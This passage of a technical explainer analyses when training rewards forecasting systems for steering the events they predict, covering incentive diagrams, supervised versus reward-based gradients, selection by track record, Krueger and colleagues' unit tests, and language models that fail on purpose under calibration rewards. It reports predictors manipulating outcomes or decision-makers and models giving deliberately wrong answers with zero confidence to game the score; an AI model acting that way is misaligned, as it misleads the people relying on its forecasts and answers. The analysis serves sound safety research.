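The diagram alone can't show whether the incentive exists for a particular set of numbers. When donors respond more weakly, as with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, the arrows stay the same but the honest report of 0.5 is best. Its loss is 0.25 whether the drive succeeds or fails, so the loss would be the same if donors had read a different forecast. The forecast still affects the event, but the predictor has no instrumental control incentive.

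The diagram also doesn't show how strong the incentive is, and the substitution test measures it poorly. With f(p) = 0.3 + 0.1p, the best report is 0.3125, which has an expected loss of 0.222. If donors behaved as if they had read a forecast of 1, the same report would have an expected loss of 0.248, an increase of 0.026. Yet reporting 0.3125 instead of the honest forecast lowers the expected loss by less than 0.0004. The test measures how much the donors' decision changes the loss by changing the event's probability, while the gain from misreporting is the difference in loss between the honest report and the best one.

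A predictor can have an instrumental control incentive on an outcome even when its best policy is to report honestly. For example, suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing, but a published forecast above 50% would frighten depositors and raise that chance to 50%. The best report is the honest one, 10%, which has an expected penalty of 0.09, while any report above 50% has an expected penalty of at least 0.25. If depositors behaved as if they had read a forecast of 90%, the report of 10% would instead have an expected penalty of 0.41. The predictor therefore benefits from not starting a panic, which counts as control under the definition.

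A test of intention separates this bank from the fundraising drive. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed that a system intends to influence a variable if some other policy would do at least as well once the effect on that variable was guaranteed. In the fundraising drive, the predictor's report of 1 raises the chance of success to 90%. If that 90% were guaranteed, the predictor would do better to report 0.9, with an expected penalty of 0.09 instead of 0.10. It reports 1 only because of the report's effect on donors. At the bank, if the 10% chance of failure were guaranteed, 10% would still be the best report, so the predictor does not count as intending to influence the outcome.

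With a strictly proper score, the test always works this way, because once the event's probability is fixed, the best report is that probability. A predictor would therefore switch if and only if its original best report was dishonest. But the test misses a predictor that chooses among honest reports. If forecasting a 10% chance of a bank run would make the chance 10%, and forecasting 60% would make it 60%, a predictor may pick 10% because it makes the outcome more certain. It would still report 10% if the probability were fixed there.

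Carey adds a second version of the test, which takes away the predictor's control instead of guaranteeing its result. The predictor still reports 10%, but depositors behave as if they had read 60%. The loss rises to 0.49, compared with the 0.24 that actually reporting 60% would give, so by this version the predictor does intend to influence the bank. Both versions use the system's own beliefs about cause and effect, so a predictor that doesn't know anyone reads its forecasts can have an incentive to influence the outcome without intending to.

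### Effects that bring no reward

A predictor can have no instrumental control incentive and still change the event a great deal, because such an incentive concerns only effects that matter to the reward. Suppose a counterfactual oracle correctly reports that a bank would have a 30% chance of failing if nobody read the forecast. When its operators publish the number, depositors may panic. The panic doesn't affect the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no reason to cause or avoid it.

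*Counterfactual control incentives*, a critique of the redesign for social media, raises the more troubling possibility that a system could learn to behave just as if it were manipulating users' later opinions, if those opinions are statistically related to the new reward. For example, a persuasive post may also be one that the user wanted to click on from the start. Carey and colleagues had similarly warned in 2020 that removing the incentive on one variable achieves little if another variable serves as a proxy for it.

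Carey's thesis therefore defines a broader notion, the impact incentive. A system has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves that variable more than a chosen distance from where some baseline policy would leave it. The path test is also looser, since the variable and the reward must both lie downstream of the decision, but the variable need not lie on a path from the decision to the reward. In the twin network, the answer affects the actual state and the reward by separate arrows, so the diagram rules out an instrumental control incentive on the actual state but leaves an impact incentive possible.

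*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which studies systems that may alter the preferences they serve, also adopts a broader definition of an incentive to influence, because the older one would class some systematic effects of optimisation as accidental side effects. The broader definitions are more relevant to concerns about how a published forecast affects the world, while the narrower one is more relevant to whether scoring a predictor on accuracy rewards it for influencing the outcome.

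### Getting the arrows right

The path test is only as reliable as the diagram. In a forecasting system, the operators can look up the arrows into the score because they are part of the design. Drawing an arrow from the forecast to the event, however, makes a claim about the world. Leaving it out means claiming that the forecast can't affect the event by any route, including through a rival predictor's forecast or a script that acts on the answer.

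Drawing more of the intermediate steps can reveal incentives that a coarse diagram leaves out. The score depends on a record of whether the fundraising drive succeeded, and only indirectly on the success itself. If the predictor can also alter the record, perhaps by covering a camera, a chain leads from its actions through the record to the score without passing through the event, and the test flags the record. If the designer had merged the event and the record into a single node, the diagram would look the same for a predictor that can change events and one that can only falsify the evidence.

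The path test is harder to apply when a system makes several decisions, because the incentive at one may depend on the others. Carey gives the example of a combination lock that opens with two nines. The choice of second digit affects whether the lock opens only if the first digit is a nine. A cautious designer can treat every decision but one as a chance event and apply the path test to that one. If no chain exists, the system has no incentive to control the outcome at that decision, whatever policy it follows at the others.

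The definition also assumes an optimal policy, and a trained system may fall well short of one. Even for an optimal system, the result depends on what the analyst counts as the agent. Carey, who credits the example to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a system that uses Q-learning, which estimates the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the analyst treats the whole system as an agent pursuing reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If the analyst treats only the last step as the agent, its goal is to pick the highest estimate. Changing the world is then a side effect, and the incentive disappears. The machine and its behaviour are the same in both diagrams, so an analyst could declare a system safe just by choosing where to draw the agent's boundary.

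In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this element of choice. They adopt the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had goals because doing so predicts its behaviour well. They call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction", especially when training ends before people start using the system. The system then receives no reward, but may still act as though it were pursuing the reward it was trained on.

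This affects which of the three diagrams applies. A forecaster trained entirely on past events belongs in the first diagram, even if thousands of people now act on its forecasts, because its answers during training could not change those events. Everitt and colleagues expect such a system to keep answering as if its forecasts had no effect. The path test can't confirm this prediction about how training carries over to use.

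## When does a forecast's effect on the event enter the training signal?

Gradient descent depends on how fast the loss changes as the forecast changes. When the forecast affects the event it predicts, this slope has one part that rewards accuracy and another that rewards steering the event. Ordinary supervised training computes only the accuracy part.

### The slope of the expected loss

When a report of p leads to an event with probability f(p), the expected quadratic loss can be written as

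f(p) − 2p·f(p) + p².

Write f′(p) for the slope of f, the rate at which the event's probability rises as the report rises. In the fundraising drive, where f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, it is 0.8 everywhere. Differentiating the loss gives f′(p) − 2f(p) − 2p·f′(p) + 2p, and collecting the terms that contain f′(p) gives

slope of expected loss = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The first part, 2(p − f(p)), is the supervised term. It is the effect of changing the report while holding the event's probability constant. It is zero at a fixed point, where the report equals the event's probability.

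The second part, f′(p)(1 − 2p), is the influence term, the effect that comes from changing the event. The factor 1 − 2p is the loss if the event happens, (1 − p)², minus the loss if it doesn't, p². A predictor that reports 0.6 loses 0.16 if the drive succeeds and 0.36 if it fails, so its loss is 0.2 lower if the drive succeeds. The influence term multiplies the difference in loss by f′(p), which is how strongly the report moves the event. The term is zero if the forecast has no effect on the event, and also at a report of exactly 0.5, where the loss is the same for both outcomes.

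For the fundraising drive, the supervised term is 0.4p − 0.2 and the influence term is 0.8 − 1.6p, so the full slope is 0.6 − 1.2p. At a report of 0.6, the supervised term is 0.04 and the influence term is −0.16, which gives a full slope of −0.12. A positive slope means that lowering the report would reduce the loss, and a negative slope means that raising it would. A method that follows only the supervised term therefore lowers the report from 0.6, while a method that follows the full slope raises it.

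The two methods lead to very different reports. Suppose each step moves the report against the slope by a tenth of its size. Under the supervised term, the report's distance from 0.5 shrinks by 4% a step, so it settles at 0.5. Under the full slope, that distance grows by 12% a step, so within 15 steps a report that starts at 0.6 reaches 1 and one that starts at 0.4 reaches 0. The full slope is zero at exactly 0.5, but the smallest disturbance starts the report moving toward 0 or 1.

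### Why a supervised update leaves out the influence term

For a live forecast p, someone waits to see whether the event happens, then records the label y, the correct answer for that training example, as 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The training program then computes the slope of (p − y)² with respect to p, which is 2(p − y). This calculation treats y as a fixed number, even if the forecast caused the outcome.

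After a report of 0.6, the drive succeeds 58% of the time, and the program computes a slope of 2(0.6 − 1) = −0.8. The drive fails the other 42% of the time, and the slope is then 1.2. The average is 0.58 × (−0.8) + 0.42 × 1.2 = 0.04, which equals the supervised term. The donors' reaction affects this average because it determines how often the label is 1, but the program never compares that frequency with the one a different report would have produced.

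Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that, for any smooth proper score, the average supervised update contains no influence term and, under suitable conditions, repeated updates settle at a fixed point. Averaging over a larger batch of outcomes doesn't change this. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, compare this kind of training to a "stop-gradient", a command in machine-learning software that makes a program treat a computed quantity as a constant. They prefer such training because it leads to honest reports and, when several reports would be honest, it doesn't search for the one that scores best. Which one emerges depends on the starting point and other incidental factors.

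A recorded outcome acts as a stop-gradient without anyone adding the command, but a simulated outcome may not. If developers train the predictor against simulated donors, and the formula for the donors' response is part of the same program, the software can calculate how the forecast changes the expected loss through that response. The influence term then enters the gradient unless the developers block it.

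Other researchers regard the missing term as a defect. A bank that uses a risk model to make loans changes how its customers behave, and it wants the lowest loss on the customers it ends up with. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, therefore restore the influence term. They compare the data that followed several past versions of the model, estimate from this how the data respond, and add the result to the ordinary slope. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) also builds a separate estimator for this term. The term has to be estimated because developers typically know the loss formula but not how the data will respond to their model, as *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) points out.

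### Why a reward-based update includes it

A reward-based method tries different reports and makes the ones that score better more likely. Suppose a predictor reports 0.5 on half of its fundraising drives and 0.7 on the other half, and publishes each forecast. Its average loss is 0.25 when it reports 0.5 and 0.226 when it reports 0.7, so training shifts it towards 0.7. The loss falls by 0.024 as the report rises by 0.2, which gives a slope of −0.12. This equals the full slope at 0.6, midway between the two reports.

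The predictor doesn't need to know f for this to work, and neither does the developer. Let π(r) be the probability that the predictor gives report r. The standard formula, known as the score-function or REINFORCE estimator, is

slope of expected score = average of [score × slope of log π(r)].

Both slopes are with respect to the model's adjustable numbers. The second gives the change in those numbers that would make a report more likely, and the score determines how much weight that change gets. The formula has no term for the donors, but their reaction has already affected the score.

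Such methods don't need to differentiate through the environment, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the belief that they do a common misunderstanding. They treat the score as a number that arrives after the action. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, likewise note that the estimator needs only sampled costs, not a model of how the world responds. As Oesterheld and colleagues point out, Q-learning also ends up at the score-maximising report rather than the honest one, because the scores it estimates include each report's effect on the event.

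Reward-based training doesn't reward steering if the forecast has no effect on the event. Suppose the training algorithm is the same and the predictor alternates between 0.5 and 0.7 as before, but nobody sees its forecasts and every drive has a 58% chance of success. The average losses are then 0.25 and 0.258. The slope is 0.04, which is just the supervised term, so training shifts the predictor towards 0.5.

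A reward-based method can also favour a report that makes later questions easier, but only if later scores count towards that report. Schulman and colleagues derive a general formula in which the weight on each random choice is the sum of all the loss terms it can influence.

Noise makes small influences hard for a reward-based method to detect. At a report of 0.7, the loss is 0.09 if the drive succeeds and 0.49 if it fails, a gap much larger than the 0.024 average advantage over reporting 0.5. Detecting that advantage at two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance, takes about 250 drives. Under the much weaker influence f(p) = 0.3 + 0.1p, distinguishing the best report, 0.3125, from the honest one, 1/3, takes nearly two million forecasts of each. These figures overstate the difficulty for a large system, because a model that answers many kinds of question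 can pool the evidence, for instance by becoming slightly more confident on all of them. Still, a reward-based method is unlikely to learn to exploit a tiny influence from a few thousand outcomes.

### Five ways to train or choose a predictor

The fundraising drive has a 50% chance of success before anyone forecasts it, and 50% is also its fixed point, so the honest report can be the same whether the forecast is sealed or published. In the election discussed earlier, the two honest reports differ because a confident published forecast keeps some of the candidate's supporters at home.

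| Regime | Does the label depend on the forecast? | Does the update reward that dependence? | Report for the drive | Report for the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-resolved questions | No | No | 0.5 | 90% |
| Live questions, sealed forecasts | No | No | 0.5 | 90% |
| Published forecasts, supervised updates | Yes | No | 0.5 | 78% |
| Published forecasts, reward-based updates | Yes | Yes | 0 or 1 | 70% |
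| Choice among checkpoints, prompts or vendors by live record | Yes, if people see the forecasts in time to act | Yes, if each candidate's forecasts affect the events that count towards its own record | The available report furthest from 0.5 | The available report nearest 70% |

The first two regimes give the same result under supervised and reward-based updates, because the forecast has no influence on the training signal. For live questions, whether this holds depends on how well the seal works. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, a post about predictors that learn only from hidden answers, states the condition as independent labelling, meaning that the predictor's answer must not affect the label, though people may read the question in the meantime.

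When forecasts are published, supervised and reward-based training can have the same readers, events and loss function. A developer might switch from supervised to reward-based training because rewards suit a language model that reasons before it answers. The switch adds the influence term without changing anything a user would notice.

### Old outcomes that earlier forecasts shaped

A predictor can't change an event that is already over, but someone else's earlier forecast may have changed it. Suppose a forecaster published 0.8 for every fundraising drive last year, and 74% of the drives succeeded. A new model trained on those records will learn to report 0.74. Its reports couldn't affect those drives, so training never rewarded it for influencing them.

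The 74% success rate comes from drives that someone had advertised as having an 80% chance of success. If the operators publish the new model's forecast of 74% instead, the chance falls to about 69%. The model will look perfectly calibrated on last year's drives but will be five percentage points too high on this year's. This is an ordinary error caused by a change in conditions, and it would occur even if the model had no incentive to steer outcomes.

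A model can learn more from records that include the old forecasts. If some drives had a published forecast of 0.5 and others 0.8, a model that sees those numbers can learn that the first group succeeded half the time and the second 74% of the time. If the forecasts didn't merely follow the strength of the drives, the model has learned part of f. Supervised training doesn't reward the model for using this knowledge to choose its own report, but the model still has it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this among the ways steering could arise without any slope that runs through the outcome. In this case, a model trains only on historical data and then operates where it knows that its forecasts matter.

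### Retraining on the previous model's effects

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes repeated retraining as a cycle in which the developer optimises the model and its deployment then shifts the data. Every label in the second round may depend on the first model's forecasts. But if each round is supervised, the developer treats those labels as fixed when fitting the new model, so no round rewards the model for having shifted them.

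For the fundraising drive, this process leads to 0.5, but it doesn't always settle. Izzo and colleagues construct a simple case in which each full retraining flips the model to the opposite end of its allowed range. With smaller steps, the model does settle, but at twice the value that would minimise the loss.

Retraining can also create misleading patterns. Suppose that in the bank-run example, which has several honest forecasts, the early forecasts happened to be low on even-numbered days and high on odd-numbered ones. Depositors react, so runs become rare on even days and common on odd days. The next model learns to predict runs from the date, and its forecasts are accurate. Its supervised term is zero on both kinds of day, so further training leaves the pattern in place. Each new batch of data then seems to confirm that the date itself affects bank runs, when it does so only through the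 forecasts. This happens even though training never rewarded the model for influence.

Influence on outcomes is rewarded again when developers compare whole training runs. Developers have to choose settings that training doesn't adjust, such as the size of each update. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if developers searched over these settings and judged them by total live score, the search would favour whatever raises that score, including influence on the outcomes. This would happen even if every update within each run were supervised.

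A "sharpening" setting pushes each forecast away from 50% before publication to correct for excessive caution. Suppose it changes the model's forecast for a drive from 0.6 to 0.9. On past drives with a 58% success rate, this change would raise the expected loss from 0.244 to 0.346, so a developer who tests the setting on old outcomes would reject it. A developer who tests it on live drives with published forecasts would adopt it, because there it lowers the expected loss from 0.244 to 0.154.

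Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish hidden, revealed and pursued incentives. An existing incentive is hidden from a learner if the learner behaves as though it were absent, revealed if the learner would pick it up given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner acts on it. In their experiments, supervised updates could hide the incentive to steer, and an outer round of selection could reveal it. They warn that developers who don't know what was hiding an incentive may expose it through a change that seems harmless.

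### People who choose by track record

An outer round of selection doesn't need software, and it can favour predictors that steer the events they forecast even when few people would call it training. A company may buy forecasts from three vendors for a year and renew the contract of the vendor with the best record. A product manager may try two prompts on the same language model, one asking for caution and the other for decisive probabilities, and keep the one with the lower loss last quarter, without changing the model itself.

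*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat isn't an agent by this definition, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a vendor's frozen model doesn't adapt to its influence on donors, but the model together with the customers who keep or drop it may adapt.

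A procedure can select for influence even when each decision depends on only one result, which can make the selection hard to see. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Oracles*, a commenter named Ofer imagines a rule that leaves a model alone whenever it meets its goal and scrambles it completely whenever it fails. Future results play no part in the rule, but the models that last are those that keep succeeding, and a model that makes its own future tasks easier will last longer. Another commenter suggests asking whether a procedure makes models with a given property more likely to emerge.

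In a version of Ofer's rule for the fundraising drive, a firm dismisses its forecaster after each drive with a probability equal to the forecaster's loss on that drive. Each time it dismisses one, it randomly hires a replacement who either always reports 0.5 or always reports 1. Forecasters who report 0.5 last four drives on average, and those who report 1 last ten. Over time, the firm therefore publishes a forecast of 1 for five drives out of seven, although it hires both kinds equally often and considers only the latest result when deciding whether to dismiss a forecaster.

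How the customer compares vendors matters as much as whether their forecasts are public. If each vendor forecasts different drives, a vendor that always reports 1 beats an honest one, just as the overconfident models did at the firm that kept its ten best out of a hundred. If two vendors forecast the same drive, both are scored on the same outcome, so a rival can benefit from the change too. Suppose one vendor publishes a forecast of 1, which raises the chance of success to 90%, and a rival sees this and privately submits 0.9 to the customer. The rival's expected loss is 0.09, while the publisher's is 0.10. Both losses include 0.09 from the event's own uncertainty, and the publisher loses another 0.01 because its forecast was too high.

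When two vendors are scored on the same outcome but disagree about it, each still gains from pushing the event towards its own forecast and away from its rival's. But neither gains an advantage over the other merely by making the event more predictable for everyone. The same distinction matters for group-relative rewards, which compare several answers a language model gives to the same question.

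A company may choose a vendor once a year from a handful of candidates, so human selection can't find the best report to three decimal places. When forecasts have little influence on the event, the choice will mostly reflect luck and skill. When their influence is strong, selection needs little data. By the two-standard-error standard, about 16 drives per vendor are enough to distinguish one that always reports 1 from one that always reports 0.5. In a market, many customers can make such choices, and Hudson counts economic competition among the selection pressures that could produce steering.

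### Why "offline" and "online" are too coarse

Developers call training offline if it uses data collected beforehand, and online if the model keeps learning as new data arrive. This distinction doesn't reliably show whether training creates an incentive to steer events. For example, a predictor whose forecasts are sealed can learn from live events every day without affecting any of them, so its training is online but gives it no incentive to steer.

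A system can learn to steer events from the effects of earlier forecasts, even if it publishes nothing and influences no one during training. Suppose a company has a log of thousands of past fundraising drives, with the forecast it published for each one and the loss that followed. If the forecasts in the log range from 0.5 to 1, those of 1 have the lowest average loss, so a Q-learning system trained on the log learns to report 1. A supervised model trained on the same log learns only from the outcomes, so the recorded losses don't affect its updates.

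Teaching a new model to imitate the forecasters with the best live records carries the same risk, because some of them may have earned those records by influencing events with confident public forecasts. Forecasters also tend to be confident about easy questions, so confident reports would have low losses even if nobody had read them. A system trained on the log without accounting for each question's difficulty may learn overconfidence that brings it no benefit.

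A predictor is rewarded for steering events only if any of the forecasts being compared could have changed the outcomes used to score them, and the procedure favours forecasts, settings or models because of the resulting scores. A developer has to check both conditions. The second check must include choices made outside the training code, such as which prompt to keep after a trial and whose contract to renew. A stricter rule would bar any selection that depends on the consequences of deployment.

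## Do trained predictors learn the steering that would score best?

Training can reward steering without producing a predictor that steers, because the predictor may never find the report that scores best. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to any patient whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No report can be correct, because a report of 70% or less leads to a 90% risk and a higher report leads to a 20% risk.

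The best-scoring report is exactly 70%. These patients then get no extra care, 90% of them die, and the expected loss is 0.13. But gradient descent doesn't settle on that report. Ordinary supervised updates raise the report when it is at or below 70%, because 90% of the patients die, and lower it when it is above 70%, because most of them survive. With small steps, the report hovers around 70% and is above it two-sevenths of the time, so two-sevenths of the patients get extra care. Overall, 70% of the patients die instead of 90%, but the expected loss is 0.21 instead of 0.13.

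### From an available gain to a learned habit

Krueger and colleagues studied this gap in 2020. They coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs, such as when a news site's recommendations change who visits it. Their definitions, given earlier, distinguish whether a learner could gain by causing such a shift from whether it learns to do so. An incentive that is present may be hidden from the learner, revealed to it (so that it would learn the behaviour with enough capacity and training) or pursued.

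In the fundraising drive, the predictor has an incentive to report 1 because donors respond to the forecast. Supervised updates hide this incentive. Reward-based updates reveal it, but a predictor trained that way on only twenty drives may still not pursue it. Machine learning developers routinely hide incentives. For example, any model would score better if it had memorised the test questions, so developers keep those questions out of the training data.

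Given these definitions, a negative result is hard to interpret. If a trained predictor doesn't steer, its training may have hidden the incentive, or the predictor may have been too weak, trained too briefly or unlucky. Krueger and colleagues therefore built tests so simple that they expected a learner to pursue any incentive its training revealed. They called these "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on pieces of code, and a learner fails if it steers.

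Reward-based learners can make their surroundings predictable when that is their explicit goal. *SMiRL* (2019) describes agents that earn more reward for states that resemble ones they have already experienced. In an unstable environment, such an agent must keep acting to hold conditions steady, whereas a novelty-seeking agent can watch things change. The unit tests instead used learners that were supposed to ignore their own influence.

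### Making the next prediction easier

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the sum of the squared errors. Both numbers average zero, so predicting 0 for each minimizes the expected loss in the current round. But if the learner's prediction for one of them is above 0.5, the other will be exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the other number's variance from the next round's loss, so it lowers the total loss in the long run if that variance is greater than 0.25.

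Learners trained by plain gradient descent almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and ranks them at a fixed interval of steps. After each ranking, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They kept the same loss function and ranked learners only by their loss on the last step of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often made the bad prediction. A large population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that steers, and frequent ranking creates more opportunities to copy it.

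The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. It earns the following rewards.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The experimenters set the learner to maximize only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it gives up immediate reward to raise the next round's.

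A simple reward-based learner trained with REINFORCE passed this test. When the experimenters added population-based training, with populations of 10, 100 or 1,000, the learners often cooperated.

In both tests, the system's influence takes effect one round later. But in the fundraising drive, donors respond before the forecaster is scored, so a learner that optimizes only its immediate reward still gains by reporting 1. A system can therefore pass these tests and still learn to steer the event it is forecasting.

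### Why ranking after every step still rewards patience

When population-based training ranks learners only after several steps, selection favours cooperation because a learner that has cooperated throughout the interval benefits at the last step from having cooperated on the one before. This does not explain why the learners also cooperated when they were ranked after every step.

Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, and a copy of it replaces another learner. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5 because it inherits a record of cooperation, but the original defector earns −0.5. From then on, both play against their own defections, so each earns −0.5 while the cooperators earn 0. If replacement continues under the same rule, selection removes both defectors within five rounds of the original switch.

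Selection favours cooperators because learners that cooperate now usually cooperated on the previous move too, and now collect the reward for it. The ranking therefore credits their current policy with a benefit that came from the previous move.

Two control experiments separated this effect from the effect of a longer horizon. In one, the outer loop used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over the interval, and learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The other used Q-learning, which keeps an average reward for each move, with no outer loop. This learner repeated its favoured move most of the time, so its average for defecting came largely from defecting twice in a row. If the previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, so the learner would defect.

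In three of the five Q-learning runs that the paper plots, cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90%. Ten of all 30 runs failed. The learner failed only when the experimenters gave it one invented memory of defecting after a defection and set its previous move to cooperation; otherwise, it always learned to defect. The failures persisted when the experimenters extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000. The result shows that a learner meant to be short-sighted can behave as if it were planning ahead, but not how often this would happen in practice.

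### Rotating the learners

The proposed remedy, context swapping, puts each learner in its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit goes to the learner that arrives next. Since selection compares learners with one another, helping a rival lowers the cooperator's rank.

This brought steering close to the level of plain learners in both unit tests, except in a population of ten ranked after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating.

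Krueger and colleagues also tried it in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and a small neural network predicts which article the user will click and uses its predictions to choose the top story. Seeing a story makes that type of user more interested in its topic, and users who like the top story become more likely to return. The audience therefore drifts under any recommender, and they tested whether selection would add to the drift.

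The experimenters used supervised updates to train 20 networks at a time, both with and without population-based training, and repeated this 20 times with matched random seeds. Population-based training ranked the networks by accuracy every ten steps. It raised accuracy faster, but it also made the mix of users change faster and users' interests change both faster and more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

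At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more drift than ordinary training when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. But accuracy here is partly a result of drift, because clicks are easier to predict once most types of user have left. The 60% threshold is therefore weak evidence about how skilled a learner has to be before it steers.

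Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the drift in the recommender, and without population-based training it mainly hampered learning. All the copies began with the same users, but each audience then changed in its own way, so a network that had adapted to one audience would move to another that liked different articles. Context swapping works when the copies stay similar enough for the same skill to succeed in all of them, which is unlikely if the learners strongly affect their environments.

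### Predictors that influence a decision

In Hudson's experiments, a prediction can affect the outcome it is scored on. A simulated decision-maker chooses among eight actions, each with different probabilities for eight possible outcomes. The predictor forecasts the outcome of every action, and the decision-maker tends to choose the action whose forecast it prefers. The predictor is scored only on its forecast for the chosen action, so it can gain by making an unpredictable action look bad.

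The gradient in these experiments ran through the decision-maker's choice, so training directly rewarded each predictor for influencing that choice. Ordinary supervised training on recorded outcomes would not do this. With no safeguard, the predictors became more accurate about the chosen action than those trained by any other method Hudson tried. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. Hudson plots these changes but gives no single figure for their size.

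The steering reinforced itself during training. The worse the forecast for an action became, the more the predictor gained by keeping the decision-maker away from that action. The gradient also pushed against correcting the forecast if a better one would make the decision-maker more likely to choose the action.

Hudson then tried to train predictors that had learned to steer to stop doing it. One method blocked the gradient through the decision, which is like training on historical data. The other methods gave each of two predictions its own score minus the other's, so making the outcome easier to predict for both would benefit neither.

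When the rival was a frozen copy that made identical predictions, steering faded about as fast as when the gradient was blocked, because the two methods produce nearly identical updates. Steering faded faster and further when random changes inside the network made the two predictions differ. This version's advantage over blocking the gradient was statistically significant, but its advantage over the identical copy was not.

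The comparison suggests that removing an incentive may be a slow way to remove behavior the incentive has already produced. One plausible reason is that when a forecast leads a decision-maker to avoid an action, few results come in that would correct the forecast. Hudson speculates that having two predictors make different predictions helps because the more accurate one gains when the decision-maker chooses the action they disagree about. An earlier version of Hudson's paper suggested instead that it helps because the decision-maker tries a wider range of actions during training.

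### Language models that fail on purpose

Experiments with language models have provided a stronger test since 2025, although the event each model influences is whether its own answer is correct. The model answers a question and states its confidence that the answer is correct. If its reward is only the negative of the Brier loss on that confidence, it can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.24.

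Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained the small model Qwen 2.5 (3B) on this reward. Its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every set of questions, including easy mathematics problems that it solved 95% of the time when rewarded only for correct answers. A logarithmic score had the same effect. Two other small models also stopped giving useful answers under both scores.

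The usual remedy is to add a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If a model has a chance p of being right, states that chance honestly, and is penalized k times the Brier loss, its expected reward is p − k·p(1 − p). When k is 1, this equals p², so a better chance of being right always brings more reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proved that this reward encourages both correct answers and honest confidence. When k is 2, the expected reward is p(2p − 1), which is negative if p is below one half, so the model does better by failing on purpose and earning 0. With a logarithmic score in place of the Brier loss, failing on purpose scores better whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

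Tan and colleagues tested both flawed rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) after training, including on HotpotQA questions with some of the source material removed.

| Questions | Correct answers only | Correctness with double Brier loss | Correctness with logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath, hard | 32.3% | 31.9% | 27.5% |
| Modified HotpotQA, easy | 62.7% | 53.0% | 20.2% |
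| Modified HotpotQA, medium | 42.5% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Modified HotpotQA, hard | 21.0% | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| DeepMath, hard | 41.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On HotpotQA, the model under the double Brier loss lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, where it sometimes gave up and answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. But its accuracy barely changed on hard BigMath problems. It must have had less than an even chance of solving many of them, so it had an incentive to fail but mostly didn't act on it.

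The choice of model mattered too. The logarithmic reward should be easier to exploit than the double Brier loss, because it makes failure advantageous over a wider range of probabilities. But Gemma 4 (E2B) kept an accuracy of 42% on modified HotpotQA under the logarithmic reward and fell to 30% under the double Brier loss. Qwen 3 (4B) declined to answer fewer than 1% of DeepMath problems under the double Brier loss, which had reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy to zero. Analysing the rewards correctly identified which ones a model could exploit, but didn't predict which models would do so.

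Damani and colleagues found a similar split with the logarithmic reward. In a toy task, a Qwen model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. Under the logarithmic reward, it soon learned to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time, which gave it zero accuracy and perfect calibration. Under the single Brier loss, its accuracy was 34.4%. The instructions mentioned the invalid answer as a choice, which made the exploit easy to find. On ordinary HotpotQA questions, training with the logarithmic reward produced no sign of deliberate failure, and accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the single Brier loss.

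These are real cases of reward-trained predictors making an event more predictable but less useful. But a model controls its own answer completely, and the benefit of failing shows up in almost any batch of training examples, whereas a forecast of an election or a share price usually has a small, noisy effect on the result. Developers already train language models to forecast real events using the negative Brier loss as the reward, as in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). No published experiment appears to have tested whether such a model learns to change the events it forecasts.

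### Could a predictor choose its report by searching?

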